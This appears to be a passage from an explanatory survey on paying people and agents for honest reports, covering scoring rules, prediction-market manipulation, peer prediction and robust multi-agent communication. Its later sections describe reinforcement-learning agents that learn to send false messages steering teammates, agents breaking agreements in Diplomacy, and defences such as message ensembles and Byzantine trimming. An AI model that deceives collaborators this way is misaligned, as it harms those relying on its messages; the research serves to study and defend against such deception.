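The Influence Limiter rewards accurate raters with influence, which doesn't motivate raters who don't want it. If a question will eventually have a clear answer, the operator can instead pay raters for accuracy using a proper scoring rule, under which honest forecasts earn the most on average. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) reports that such rules have worked well in weather forecasting, economic forecasting and risk analysis.

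### Why honesty pays best

The most obvious way to pay forecasters encourages them to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability r earns r dollars if the event happens and 1 − r dollars if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks the probability is 0.6 expects to earn $0.52 by reporting 0.6 and $0.60 by reporting 1, so they will claim to be certain.

The quadratic rule instead pays 1 minus the squared error, which is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. A forecaster whose real probability is p expects to earn

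$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-r^2]=1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2$$

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and lowers the payment otherwise, so an honest report earns the most. Exaggerating by 0.1 costs 0.01 dollars on average, and exaggerating by 0.2 costs 0.04 dollars.

This proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about the payment. Suppose the forecaster also gains k dollars times the probability the audience ends up believing, as a company's adviser might when investors are listening. If the audience takes reports at face value, the forecaster's best report is p + k/2. With k = 0.2, a forecaster who believes 0.6 will report 0.7. The operator can reduce the exaggeration to k/(2B) by making the scoring payment B times larger, but can't eliminate it this way.

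An audience that knows k can subtract k/(2B) from the report and recover p exactly, unless p is so close to 1 that the forecaster has no room to exaggerate by the full amount. The forecaster still stops at k/(2B) when the audience does this, because each further step of exaggeration reduces the expected payment by more than the last. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the department could answer any discount with more padding, because padding carried no penalty. An audience that doesn't know about the stake will believe a number that is too high.

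The outside stake can also be in the event itself. A homeowner who would be ruined by a flood needs money most if the flood comes, so they may overstate its probability to earn more in that case. Forecasters who want to look skilled have another reason to misreport their beliefs.

### Paying for changes to a shared forecast

An operator who pays forecasters separately pays more in total with each one added and ends up with many different forecasts. Hanson's solution is the *market scoring rule*, which keeps a single current forecast that anyone may change. Once the outcome is known, whoever made a change receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's, and owes money if the difference is negative.

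In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the forecast from q to r receives

$$b\ln\frac{r}{q}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad b\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}\ \text{ if it doesn't}$$

The liquidity parameter b sets the size of the stakes. The table follows three traders when b is 100 dollars.

| Change to the forecast | Dollars received if the event happens | Dollars received if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
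| First trader: 0.5 to 0.7 | 33.65 | −51.08 |
| Second trader: 0.7 to 0.6 | −15.42 | 28.77 |
| Third trader: 0.6 to 0.9 | 40.55 | −138.63 |
| Total | 58.78 | −160.94 |

The totals equal what a single trader would have received for moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9. Each trader's new score is the next trader's old score, so the intermediate scores cancel out. The sponsor who funds the market therefore pays only for the difference between the first forecast and the last. If the first forecast is 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 dollars, however many people trade.

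In the earlier *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson describes the result as a simple scoring rule when few people take part and an automated market maker, a trader who always offers to buy and sell, when many do. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if some event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Hanson also proves that only the logarithmic version prevents a conditional bet from changing the forecast for its condition. For example, a bet that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday leaves the forecast for Monday unchanged, so nobody can shift that forecast without risking money on it.

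A trader who changes the forecast only once does best by moving it to the probability they believe, but one who can trade again may have a reason to mislead. Suppose a trader knows that the event will happen. Raising the forecast from 0.5 almost to 1 would earn them 69 dollars. If they first lower it to 0.3, a gullible trader may take this as evidence against the event and lower it to 0.1. The first trader has lost 51 dollars but can now earn 230 by raising the forecast almost to 1, for a total of 179. The extra 110 dollars comes from the gullible trader. If nobody reacts to the first move, the total is 69 dollars, the same as for honest trading. If somebody else corrects the forecast before the first trader can, the trick loses money.

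### What a false price costs

Now suppose that 0.5 is the correct probability and a manipulator wants the public to see 0.8. Moving the price there earns 47 dollars if the event happens and loses 92 if it doesn't. Each is equally likely, so the expected loss is

$$-b\left(\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.5}+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.5}\right)\approx 0.223\,b$$

or about 22 dollars. Anyone who gains more than that from the false price will be willing to pay. Smaller lies are much cheaper.

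| False price, when 0.5 is correct | Expected cost in dollars (b = 100) |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 2.04 |
| 0.70 | 8.72 |
| 0.80 | 22.31 |
| 0.90 | 51.08 |
| 0.99 | 161.45 |

The sponsor can raise these costs by raising b, but this also raises its own possible loss. For a dishonest move from 0.5 to 0.8 to cost a million dollars, b would have to be about 4.5 million, and the sponsor could lose 3.1 million dollars.

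### The argument that manipulators improve prices

The manipulator expects to lose 22 dollars, and the false price lasts only until somebody corrects it. A trader who knows that 0.5 is right can move the price back and expect to earn the same 22 dollars. The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* concludes that we should expect manipulators to make prices more accurate. They trade for reasons unrelated to the truth, so they lose money on average, and their losses attract traders who know more. If finding the right price costs 15 dollars, nobody will pay to check a price that is probably correct already, but it may be worth checking one that a manipulator has probably moved.

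The claim is about average accuracy when other traders can prepare for manipulation. If their trades are already fixed, a manipulator who buys more pushes the price further from the truth.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) formalizes the argument. In the model, a manipulator wants the price near a target that the other traders don't know exactly. The average target has no effect on prices, presumably because traders expect that much bias and allow for it. More uncertainty about the target can improve average accuracy, because it makes informed trading more profitable.

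For this to work in practice, somebody must be able to find out the right price, have enough money to move the market, and act before anyone relies on the false price. They must also recognise that the manipulator's trade is manipulation. Suppose the price jumps from 0.5 to 0.8, and the other traders think it equally likely that the buyer had good evidence for 0.8 or knew nothing. Their probability is now 0.65, so they will push the price only halfway back. If the buyer was a manipulator, half of the false move remains until someone with independent evidence trades.

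### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested the argument in experimental markets for an asset worth 0, 40 or 100, each equally likely. Every trader received a clue that ruled out one of the two wrong values, so the traders knew the answer collectively but not individually. In some markets, half the traders also earned more if the price was higher. These traders made higher offers, but prices were just as accurate as in markets without them, because the other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they would trade.

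That is encouraging about manipulators whose aim is obvious to everyone, but Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) present contrary laboratory evidence in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. In their experiments, well-funded manipulators with a single aim could make the price uninformative and mislead the people who relied on it.

A manipulator can also do harm without moving the price. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers chose policies after looking at market prices. When manipulators were present, managers made too little use of the information in the price. Suspicion of manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when there was no manipulation. The tamperer in an earlier example caused the same loss by making a receiver ignore good evidence.

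### One trader in the 2012 election

*Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examines every trade in the 2012 US presidential election market on Intrade, an online exchange. The market had about 6,300 accounts and more than $230 million in wagers. One account placed about a quarter of all the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $7 million.

On the afternoon of Election Day, Intrade had standing offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 percent and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71 percent. Anyone who wanted to push Barack Obama's price above that level would first have had to buy all the contracts on offer. The price barely moved for hours, while Obama's price on Betfair, a rival exchange, rose as results came in. The trader spent over 375,000 dollars during 90 minutes that evening to keep Obama's price on Intrade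 from rising. The trader stopped at about 9 p.m., as voting ended in Colorado, and Intrade's price quickly jumped to Betfair's.

The trader's losses did go to people on the other side of the bets, as the subsidy argument predicts. But this didn't correct the price in time. Early that evening, taking all the offers would have required over 100,000 dollars, and traders couldn't transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. For months before Election Day, Obama's price had been 5 to 10 percentage points lower on Intrade than on Betfair. Anyone who wanted to profit from the gap needed money on both exchanges and had to deal in two currencies.

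Rothschild and Sethi can't be sure that this was manipulation. The trader may simply have believed in Romney, although Romney contracts were cheaper on Betfair. The trader may also have been hedging against stock market losses, but share prices didn't respond to the candidates' chances in the way such a hedge would require. A third explanation is that the trader wanted Romney's campaign to look stronger to donors, volunteers and voters. Rothschild and Sethi doubt that this worked, since anyone could compare the two exchanges and people were already discussing possible manipulation. They also point out that supporting Romney's price in the final hours cost less than a primetime television advertisement.

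### Random bets in 817 markets

It is hard to tell from one election what the price would have been without the trader. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided this problem by running an experiment on Manifold, a site where people traded in a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. Their bets raised the price by 5 percentage points in the first group and lowered it by 5 points in the second, and they left the third alone.

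| Time after the bets | Gap between the raised and lowered groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| 7 days | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Rasooly and Rozzi found that more than half of the effect of an uninformed bet on a prediction market's price remained after two months. They studied only markets whose price could be moved for the equivalent of two dollars or less.

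Earlier evidence had suggested the opposite. In a 1998 experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, the effect of large bets on racehorses disappeared within about 20 minutes, although he cancelled the bets after about 12. A 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation had little effect on prices, except briefly.

Rasooly and Rozzi offer two reasons why prices don't recover fully. Traders dislike risk and have limited money, so they bet too little to restore the price fully. In a simulation with 11 traders whose opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, this effect alone left about 60 percent of a 5-point change in place. Traders may also treat the new price as evidence and change their opinions. In the extreme case where they adopt the market price as their belief, the price never recovers.

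The differences between markets mostly fit this explanation. When the same question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, 47 percent of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 23 percent for other questions. In markets with more traders than the median, 33 percent disappeared, compared with 17 percent in those with fewer. The statistical evidence for both differences is weak, and Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random. In markets with the most recent trading, about half of the effect disappeared within a week, and the evidence for that difference is somewhat stronger.

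They repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, moving each price by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices recovered faster but were still higher in the raised group than in the lowered group on all six days with full data.

These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders in the main experiment, and correcting one would have earned very little. So the results don't refute the claim that large losses attract informed traders, but they do show that a market can leave a small error uncorrected for a long time. If a price was accurate, a random 5-point error adds only 0.0025 to its expected squared error, which hardly matters to somebody who wants a rough estimate. It matters more if a decision depends on a threshold, as the judge's did in the prosecutor example, because a few points can change the decision.

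A determined manipulator could probably have a larger effect than these random bets did. Rasooly and Rozzi traded only once in each market, and they suggest that repeated bets of varying size, or misleading comments, might have larger effects. A very large price jump could backfire, though, because traders are less likely to mistake it for news.

### Who decides what happened

All these payments depend on somebody deciding the outcome, so a trader who can influence that decision can profit from an inaccurate report. In the earlier example, a manipulator who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 expects to lose 22 dollars, but one who can also make the market settle as "yes" is certain to gain 47 dollars.

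Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, describes how this risk arises on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. When traders disagree about an outcome, Polymarket passes the question to a service called UMA, where holders of a digital token vote. People with more tokens have more votes, most voters are anonymous, and they may vote on questions they have bet on.

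Over the previous year, the Journal could link at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money at stake. The ten largest holders usually controlled more than half of the votes. More than 1,150 bets led to disputes in the first months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, though Polymarket says only 0.2 percent of its contracts reach a vote.

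In one case, a trader in British Columbia bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah wouldn't agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87 percent of the votes were for counting this as a ceasefire with Hezbollah. In another, voters had to decide whether a livestreamer's pregnancy announcement was "credible". Both questions were ambiguous, and losing a dispute doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The foundation that oversees UMA says it has seen no credible evidence of manipulation. One voter admitted that he routinely bet on the disputes he voted on, and argued that voters without money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

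UMA also fines people who vote with the minority, to encourage correct answers. But the fine rewards voters for predicting how others will vote. A voter who thinks the answer is "no" but expects the ten largest holders to vote "yes" avoids the fine by voting "yes".

### When nobody ever learns the answer

Some questions, such as whether a film was enjoyable or an essay was well argued, never get an official answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed a way to pay for honest reports on such questions and called it *peer prediction*. The operator uses each person's report to predict another person's report, and pays the first person according to how accurate the prediction is.

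Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of two reviewers gets an independent impression that is right 80 percent of the time. A reviewer with a good impression should assign probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 to the other having a good impression too. A reviewer with a bad impression should assign 0.32. The operator therefore converts a report of "good" into a forecast of 0.68 that the other reviewer will say "good", and a report of "bad" into a forecast of 0.32. The operator then pays each reviewer by the quadratic rule, scoring the forecast against the other's report instead of the truth.

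| What the reviewers do | Expected payment |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.78 each |
| One reports the opposite of their impression, the other is honest | 0.65 for the one who lies |
| Both report the opposite of their impressions | 0.78 each |
| Both always say "good" | 0.90 each |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer earns the most by being honest too, because the operator's forecast then matches what that reviewer believes. But the two can earn more by agreeing to always say "good" without looking at the product, and one person with two accounts can do this alone.

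The operator also has to know the probabilities in advance to work out 0.68 and 0.32. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) removes this requirement by asking each person two questions: what their own answer is, and what share of people will give each answer. Let x̄ be the actual share who give an answer, and let ȳ be the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. Someone who gives answer k and predicts the shares y receives

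$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, with a weight α that the operator chooses.

Suppose many people review a product that is in fact good. Then 80 percent have a good impression and predict that 68 percent will say "good", while the other 20 percent have a bad impression and predict that 32 percent will say "good". The geometric mean of these predictions is 58 percent. "Good" is therefore more common than predicted and earns ln(0.80/0.58), or about 0.31. "Bad" has an actual share of 20 percent and a geometric mean prediction of 37 percent, so it earns about −0.62.

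Reviewers don't know in advance which answer will be surprisingly common, but their own impression is a clue. A reviewer with a good impression thinks the product is good with probability 0.8, and so expects 0.13 from the first part for saying "good" and −0.43 for saying "bad". Reviewers do best by answering honestly as long as the others do.

Coordination is still a problem. If everybody reverses their answers and their predictions, all the payments stay the same, much as reversing every signal doesn't show up in a sender's record. If everybody says "good" and predicts that everybody will, they all receive zero. When α is 1, honest reviewers also receive zero on average, because the 0.13 they expect to lose on their predictions offsets what they expect to gain on their answers, and they have to take the trouble to try the product. With a smaller α, honest reviewers receive more than they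 would if everybody agreed to say "good", but people can still agree to report on something easier to observe, such as whether the packaging looks expensive. An operator who sees only the reports can't tell whether they describe the product or the packaging.

### Paying for reasons

A reported probability also doesn't show what evidence it is based on. Alice's and Bob's reports of 0.8 together supported about 0.94 only because their signals were independent. If two experts each report 0.8 after reading the same study, the combined probability should still be 0.8. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) designed a payment for experts who give their reasons as well as their probabilities, so that later experts can tell which information is new.

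They measure how much this helps in a model where any two experts share a fraction ρ of their evidence. If t experts report only numbers, their combined evidence is worth, on average, as much as

$$\frac{t}{1+(t-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. When ρ is one half, ten experts are worth only 1.8, and no number of experts can be worth more than 2. If the experts also give reasons, the value depends on how the overlap is arranged. If all ten know the same half and each has a different other half, their evidence comes close to 5.5 experts' worth, because listeners can count the shared half once and add ten separate halves. If new experts quickly run out of new things to say, ten are worth about 2.0, so reasons add little beyond getting there sooner.

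The experts report one at a time to a supervisor, who reads everything and updates a public forecast. When the outcome is known, the operator uses the logarithmic market scoring rule to pay each expert for the change their report made to the supervisor's forecast. The operator also pays the supervisor for how accurate the forecast was after each report.

This isn't enough to get reasons, because writing them takes effort. If the supervisor believes the experts, a bare number will move the forecast just as far as a number with an explanation. The supervisor therefore commits in advance to ignoring any report that comes without reasons. An expert who gives none earns nothing, and the operator sets the payments high enough to cover the effort of writing reasons. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that it is then an equilibrium for all the experts to report their real probabilities and reasons.

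Experts have less incentive to report their reasons truthfully than their probabilities. An expert who reports the right probability earns just as much with a false explanation that would lead to the same probability. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying experts for the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, since a false explanation makes it harder for later experts to separate new evidence from old.

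They also sketch a version for questions that never get an answer. After each report, there is a small fixed chance that the process ends, and the final forecast is then treated as the true answer. An expert can't easily predict or control a forecast that many later experts may revise. This protection only works if the later experts are independent, so somebody who controls enough of them could still decide what counts as true.

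The proofs assume that experts and supervisor share a prior, reason perfectly and have no outside stake. Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments for later work. For an expert with an outside stake, moving the supervisor's probability from a correct 0.5 to 0.8 still costs an expected 0.223 times the scale of the payments, as before. But the expert now needs an argument that would justify 0.8, and every later expert can earn money by showing the supervisor what is wrong with it.

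## Agents trained to send and use messages

Software agents can start with messages that mean nothing and learn by trial and error what to send and how to respond, whereas an expert who writes out reasons for a supervisor uses words that both already understand. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents act in a shared environment, receive numerical rewards, and adjust their behaviour to receive more. A neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, determines each agent's actions from its observations.

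*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common way to add a communication channel. At time t, agent i receives its own observation o and the messages m that the other agents sent a moment earlier. Its network π then produces an action a and a new message:

$$(a^i_t,\,m^i_t)=\pi^i\big(o^i_t,\{m^j_{t-1}\}_{j\neq i}\big)$$

Each message is a vector, or list of numbers. If a slightly different message would have led the receiver to an action that increased the team's reward, training shifts the sender's network toward sending that message. It also shifts the receiver's network toward making better use of the messages it receives. After many rounds, some pattern of numbers may come to mean "I have already searched the left side", although nobody chose that meaning.

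Agents in a team trained this way are naive receivers, because they have only received messages from teammates who share their goal. They have learned what messages imply when honest agents send them, and training gave them no reason to allow for any other kind of sender.

### One selfish agent in a cooperative team

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) showed how much a single selfish agent can gain from such a team. The agents moved around a grid, saw only their immediate surroundings, and exchanged messages with agents nearby. In two coverage tasks, each of six agents earned a reward for entering a cell that no agent had visited. One task rewarded new cells anywhere on the map, and the other only those in the right-hand half. In a path-planning task, 16 agents earned rewards for time spent at their own goals, and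 no two could occupy the same cell.

Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained the whole team to maximize its total reward. They then replaced one member with an agent that maximized only its own reward, and trained it while the others' networks stayed fixed. Finally, they resumed training the rest of the team.

Nobody instructed the selfish agent to lie. Its training adjusts its parameters θ in the direction

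$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j\nabla_\theta\log\pi^j(a^j\mid z)\,A\Big]$$

Here π^j(a^j | z) is the probability that agent j takes the action it took, given what all the agents observed. A is how much better the selfish agent did than expected. The sum includes the teammates because their actions depend on the selfish agent's messages. If a message happens to steer a teammate away from unvisited cells, and the selfish agent then collects the reward for those cells, training makes that kind of message more likely.

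The table gives the average reward of a cooperative agent, followed by that of the selfish agent.

| Task | Fully cooperative team | Selfish agent can't send messages | Selfish agent sends messages | After the team adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, whole map | 67.1 | 58.6 and 45.5 | 45.6 and 103.7 | 60.8 and 32.9 |
| Coverage, right half | 52.9 | 47.5 and 27.6 | 34.8 and 90.9 | 50.8 and 10.4 |
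| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 and 17.8 | 8.9 and 37.7 | 27.1 and 5.6 |

The selfish agent's reward more than doubled in every task when it could send messages. The cooperative agents lost about a third of their reward in the coverage tasks and more than two thirds in path planning. With one liar sending messages, they did worse than a cooperative team with no communication, which scored 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4 on the three tasks.

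To check whether the messages were false, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct what a sender had seen from the message it sent. The reconstructions were accurate for cooperative agents, but for the selfish agent they showed a false map of where it had been. The lying depended on a conflict of interest, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. When the agents worked in separate areas and had nothing to compete for, the selfish agent's messages made no difference.

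Once the team could adapt, it recovered most of its loss, and the liar ended up earning less than it had when it stayed silent. This is encouraging, but Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to later work, so the liar could not adapt in response. Crawford and Sobel's department could respond to every discount by padding more, and a retrained liar might similarly find a new lie. The team also trained against the actual liar, which a team in real use might not be able to do until the liar had already caused harm.

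An outsider who can alter messages in transit can manipulate a team without having a member on it. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) shows that an attacker with full knowledge of the agents' networks can calculate which messages to one victim are most worth changing.

### Deciding many times on a few messages

A receiver can limit the damage from false messages without identifying who is lying. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) propose a *message ensemble* in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. During training, an agent learns to act on a small random subset of the messages it receives. Once trained, it works out which action it would take for every subset of that size. It then takes the most common action if it is choosing among separate options, or the median if the action is a quantity such as a speed.

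Suppose an agent receives n messages, of which an attacker has changed at most C in any way it likes, and each subset contains k messages. The guarantee for the median requires that more than half of the subsets contain no false message:

$$\binom{n-C}{k}>\frac12\binom{n}{k}$$

With ten messages, two of them false, the numbers are as follows.

| Messages in each subset | Possible subsets | Subsets with no false message | Share |
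|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 2 | 45 | 28 | 62% |
| 3 | 120 | 56 | 47% |

Subsets of two messages are therefore safe, unlike subsets of three. Single messages are safer still, but an agent that considers messages one at a time can't combine what two teammates saw.

When most subsets are clean, the median lies between the lowest and highest actions that clean subsets produce. If these are driving at 40 and 50 miles an hour, the agent will drive at some speed in that range. However, an action within the range can still be worse than those at either end. If half the clean subsets produce steering left around an obstacle and half produce steering right, the median could be to drive straight into it.

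With voting, the guarantee applies only if the winning action gets at least 18 votes. Of the 45 pairs, 17 contain a false message, so an action with that many votes must have the support of at least one clean pair. The agent can check this by counting the votes. If the clean pairs split their 28 votes evenly among several options, 17 coordinated false votes could win, but the agent would know that the guarantee didn't apply.

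Sun and colleagues tested the method on nine agents searching for food and on ten distributors managing stock for 300 buyers. An attacker trained to do as much harm as possible sometimes left undefended agents worse off than agents that ignored all messages. Agents that had practised against two such attackers during training did no better. Agents using subsets of two messages performed about as well with one or two false messages as with none. They still did better than the others with three false messages, where the guarantee no longer held.

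The method needs no extra training, but an agent with ten messages must run its network 45 times for each decision. The agent can save time by sampling fewer subsets, and using even one random pair of messages gave much better results under attack than using all of them.

The method also ignores lone witnesses. If only one of ten honest teammates has seen a hazard, its warning appears in just nine of the 45 pairs, and the other 36 will outvote those nine. The receiver can't tell that teammate from a lone liar. Sun and colleagues rely on honest messages overlapping enough to suggest similar decisions, which is reasonable for agents looking at the same scene but less so for agents sent to look at different ones. They also assume that fewer than half of the messages are false, so the guarantee offers little protection if the attacker can add members at will, like fake raters on a website.

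Later work mostly looks for protection with less overhead. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) criticises defences that detect and repair suspicious messages for leaving the team's way of communicating unchanged, and instead uses attacks during training to change it. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) lists message ensembles among the defences that add communication stages and overhead. It replaces learned vectors with human-readable symbols, encoded to survive corruption in transit. This should help against a noisy or tampered channel, but presumably not against a sender who correctly encodes a false symbol.

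### Dropping the highest and lowest reports

When all the messages are numbers about the same thing, agents can use a simpler defence that needs no neural network. Engineers have long studied *distributed consensus*, in which sensors or robots each start with a number and exchange values until they agree. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, analyse networks where up to f members are *Byzantine*, which means they may send anything, cooperate with one another, and know everything about the system. In each round, an honest agent sorts the values it received, drops the f lowest and the f highest, and averages the rest with its own.

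Suppose nine honest thermometers read 16, 17, 18 and so on up to 24 degrees, and two liars both report 1,000. A plain average of all eleven would be about 198. The thermometer that reads 20 drops 16, 17 and both false values, and averages the remaining six with its own to get 21. The liars have moved it by one degree, and any false report of 24 or more would have had the same effect.

A false value can survive the trimming only if it lies within the honest range. If a false value above every honest one survived, the f values dropped from the top would have to be at least as high. They would therefore be false too, which would require f + 1 liars. *An Analysis of Multi-hop Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus with Local Communication* (2021) gives this as the reason liars can't move honest machines arbitrarily far. The message ensemble's median offers the same kind of protection, but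 it compares decisions instead of reports, so it also works when messages are vectors, which can't be sorted.

Even if every agent can talk to every other, trimming can guarantee that the honest agents will agree only if the group has more than three times as many members as liars. A group of three agents with one liar shows why. Honest Alice starts at 0 and honest Bob at 10, and neither may leave the range of the honest values. The liar tells Alice −5 and tells Bob 15.

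Alice knows that one of the others may be lying, but not which. If Bob is lying, the honest values are 0 and −5, so she mustn't go above 0. If the other agent is lying, the honest values are 0 and 10, so she mustn't go below 0. She therefore has to stay at 0. Bob has to stay at 10 for the same reason, and the liar can repeat the trick forever. The same argument applies to three groups of f agents each. With a fourth agent, Alice hears three values and can safely use the one left after she drops the highest and the lowest.

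The liar succeeds by telling Alice and Bob different things. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) distinguishes Byzantine agents, which can do this, from *malicious* ones, which may lie but must broadcast the same value to all their neighbours. If the liar is malicious, three agents, including the liar, are enough for Alice and Bob to converge. In W-MSR, a common version of trimming, an agent drops up to f values above its own and up to f below it. If the liar broadcasts 15, Alice drops the 15, keeps Bob's 10 and moves to 5. If it broadcasts 6, Alice and Bob both keep the 6 and move toward it. Either way, the gap between them halves in each round.

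Real robots can rarely all communicate directly with one another. Vaidya and colleagues show that each agent must then receive values from at least 2f + 1 others, and that the shape of the network also matters. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) starts from a known sufficient condition for W-MSR to work despite malicious robots. Roughly, for any two separate groups of robots, enough of their members must receive values from at least f + 1 robots outside their own group, so that trimming can't discard every outside value. Checking every pair of groups takes a lot of computation, so the paper replaces this condition with one on how many neighbours each robot has. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) shows that some of the honest robots can still reach agreement in networks too sparse for the usual guarantees.

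The one-degree error in the thermometer example matters more when agents are learning. In some systems, agents share the parameters of their networks and average them. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that false values within the accepted range then bias what the agents learn, and that agents who trim their neighbours' values separately keep different subsets of them. In its method, every agent passes on what it receives, so the same update arrives by several routes and the receiver can compare the copies. This is meant to protect against attackers who alter messages on some of the links. Matching copies show that nobody changed the message on the way, but not that the original sender was honest.

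### Working out why the speaker would say it

Ensembles and trimming need only an upper limit on the number of liars. They don't use information about the liars' goals, although a receiver who knew those goals could often learn more. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Gmytrasiewicz (2020) designed agents that reason explicitly about whether a speaker has a motive to be sincere.

The listener keeps probabilities for combinations of a state of the world s and a model θ of the speaker, which includes the speaker's beliefs and goals. In simplified form, after a message m it updates by

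$$p(s,\theta'\mid m)\;\propto\;\sum_{\theta,\,o}p(m\mid\theta')\,p(\theta'\mid o,\theta)\,p(o\mid s,\theta)\,p(s,\theta)$$

Reading from the right, the factors are what the listener already believed, how accurately the speaker observes the world, how the observation o would change the speaker's own beliefs, and how likely a speaker with those beliefs is to send this message. Gmytrasiewicz calls the last of these *sincerity*. The listener doesn't have to guess it, because it can work out what each message would be worth to such a speaker. Leaving out physical actions,

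$$p(m\mid\theta')=\frac{e^{\lambda U(m)}}{\sum_{m'}e^{\lambda U(m')}}$$

where U is the message's value to the speaker and λ measures how reliably the speaker picks the best one. An honest report is credible when honesty pays.

In the example game, one door hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Each of two agents can listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 60 percent of the time. They do well if they both open the door with the gold, badly if they both open the tiger's door, and worst if they open different doors. An agent that listens alone needs seven growls from the left to be 94 percent sure that the tiger is there. If two agents who want the same thing also tell each other their probabilities, and both keep hearing growls from the left, each needs only four. The listener also keeps track of what the speaker learned from it, so that it doesn't count its own evidence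 twice.

Suppose an agent has heard two growls from the left and puts the probability at 0.69. A partner who is certainly sincere then says "0.6", which only a growl from the left could have produced. The report counts as much as a third growl from the left and raises the probability to 0.77. If the agent thinks the partner is equally likely to be sincere or an enemy that would say "0.6" whatever it heard, the probability rises only to 0.72. Gmytrasiewicz describes this kind of suspicion but leaves a full treatment of deception to later work.

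The speaker may also model the listener, and the listener's model of the speaker may include that model. Gmytrasiewicz stops this nesting at a chosen depth, where the simplest listener mixes what it hears into its own beliefs. No agent can model another as more sophisticated than itself, so a speaker that reasons one level deeper than the listener may still deceive it.

An agent that considers M possible models of its partner at each of l levels must solve about M^l planning problems, which is 1,000 for ten models and three levels. For a fixed number of steps, these problems are PSPACE-hard, which in practice usually means that the computation grows exponentially with their size. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every such problem. Since a message can be any probability, the agent also has infinitely many messages to consider unless it approximates.

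*In Trust We Survive* (2026), by contrast, uses agents that store only a few numbers each, including a level of trust that rises or falls with their own rewards. The method needs very little computation, but it uses no messages and doesn't distinguish between other agents, so it can't help an agent decide which of two speakers to believe.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Gmytrasiewicz notes that a listener may have reason to trust a speaker it can punish later. The board game Diplomacy is a good place to test this. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to hold 18 wins. Players usually need help from others to advance, so they negotiate before each turn. They then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

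*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that used a simple formal language to make agreements. In one version, two agents could agree not to attack each other on the next turn. In another, they could agree on exactly what each would do. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't.

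The researchers then made it optional to keep agreements. Some agents, called deviators, agreed to a deal and then chose their own best move, assuming the other side would keep the deal. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their deals.

Kramár and colleagues tested two responses to agents that broke agreements, called deviators. Some agents refused to make deals with a deviator for the rest of the game, which greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes eliminated it. Others punished the deviator by maximizing V_i − V_j, their own chance of winning minus the deviator's, instead of V_i alone. When most players were punishers, deviators won less often than punishers did.

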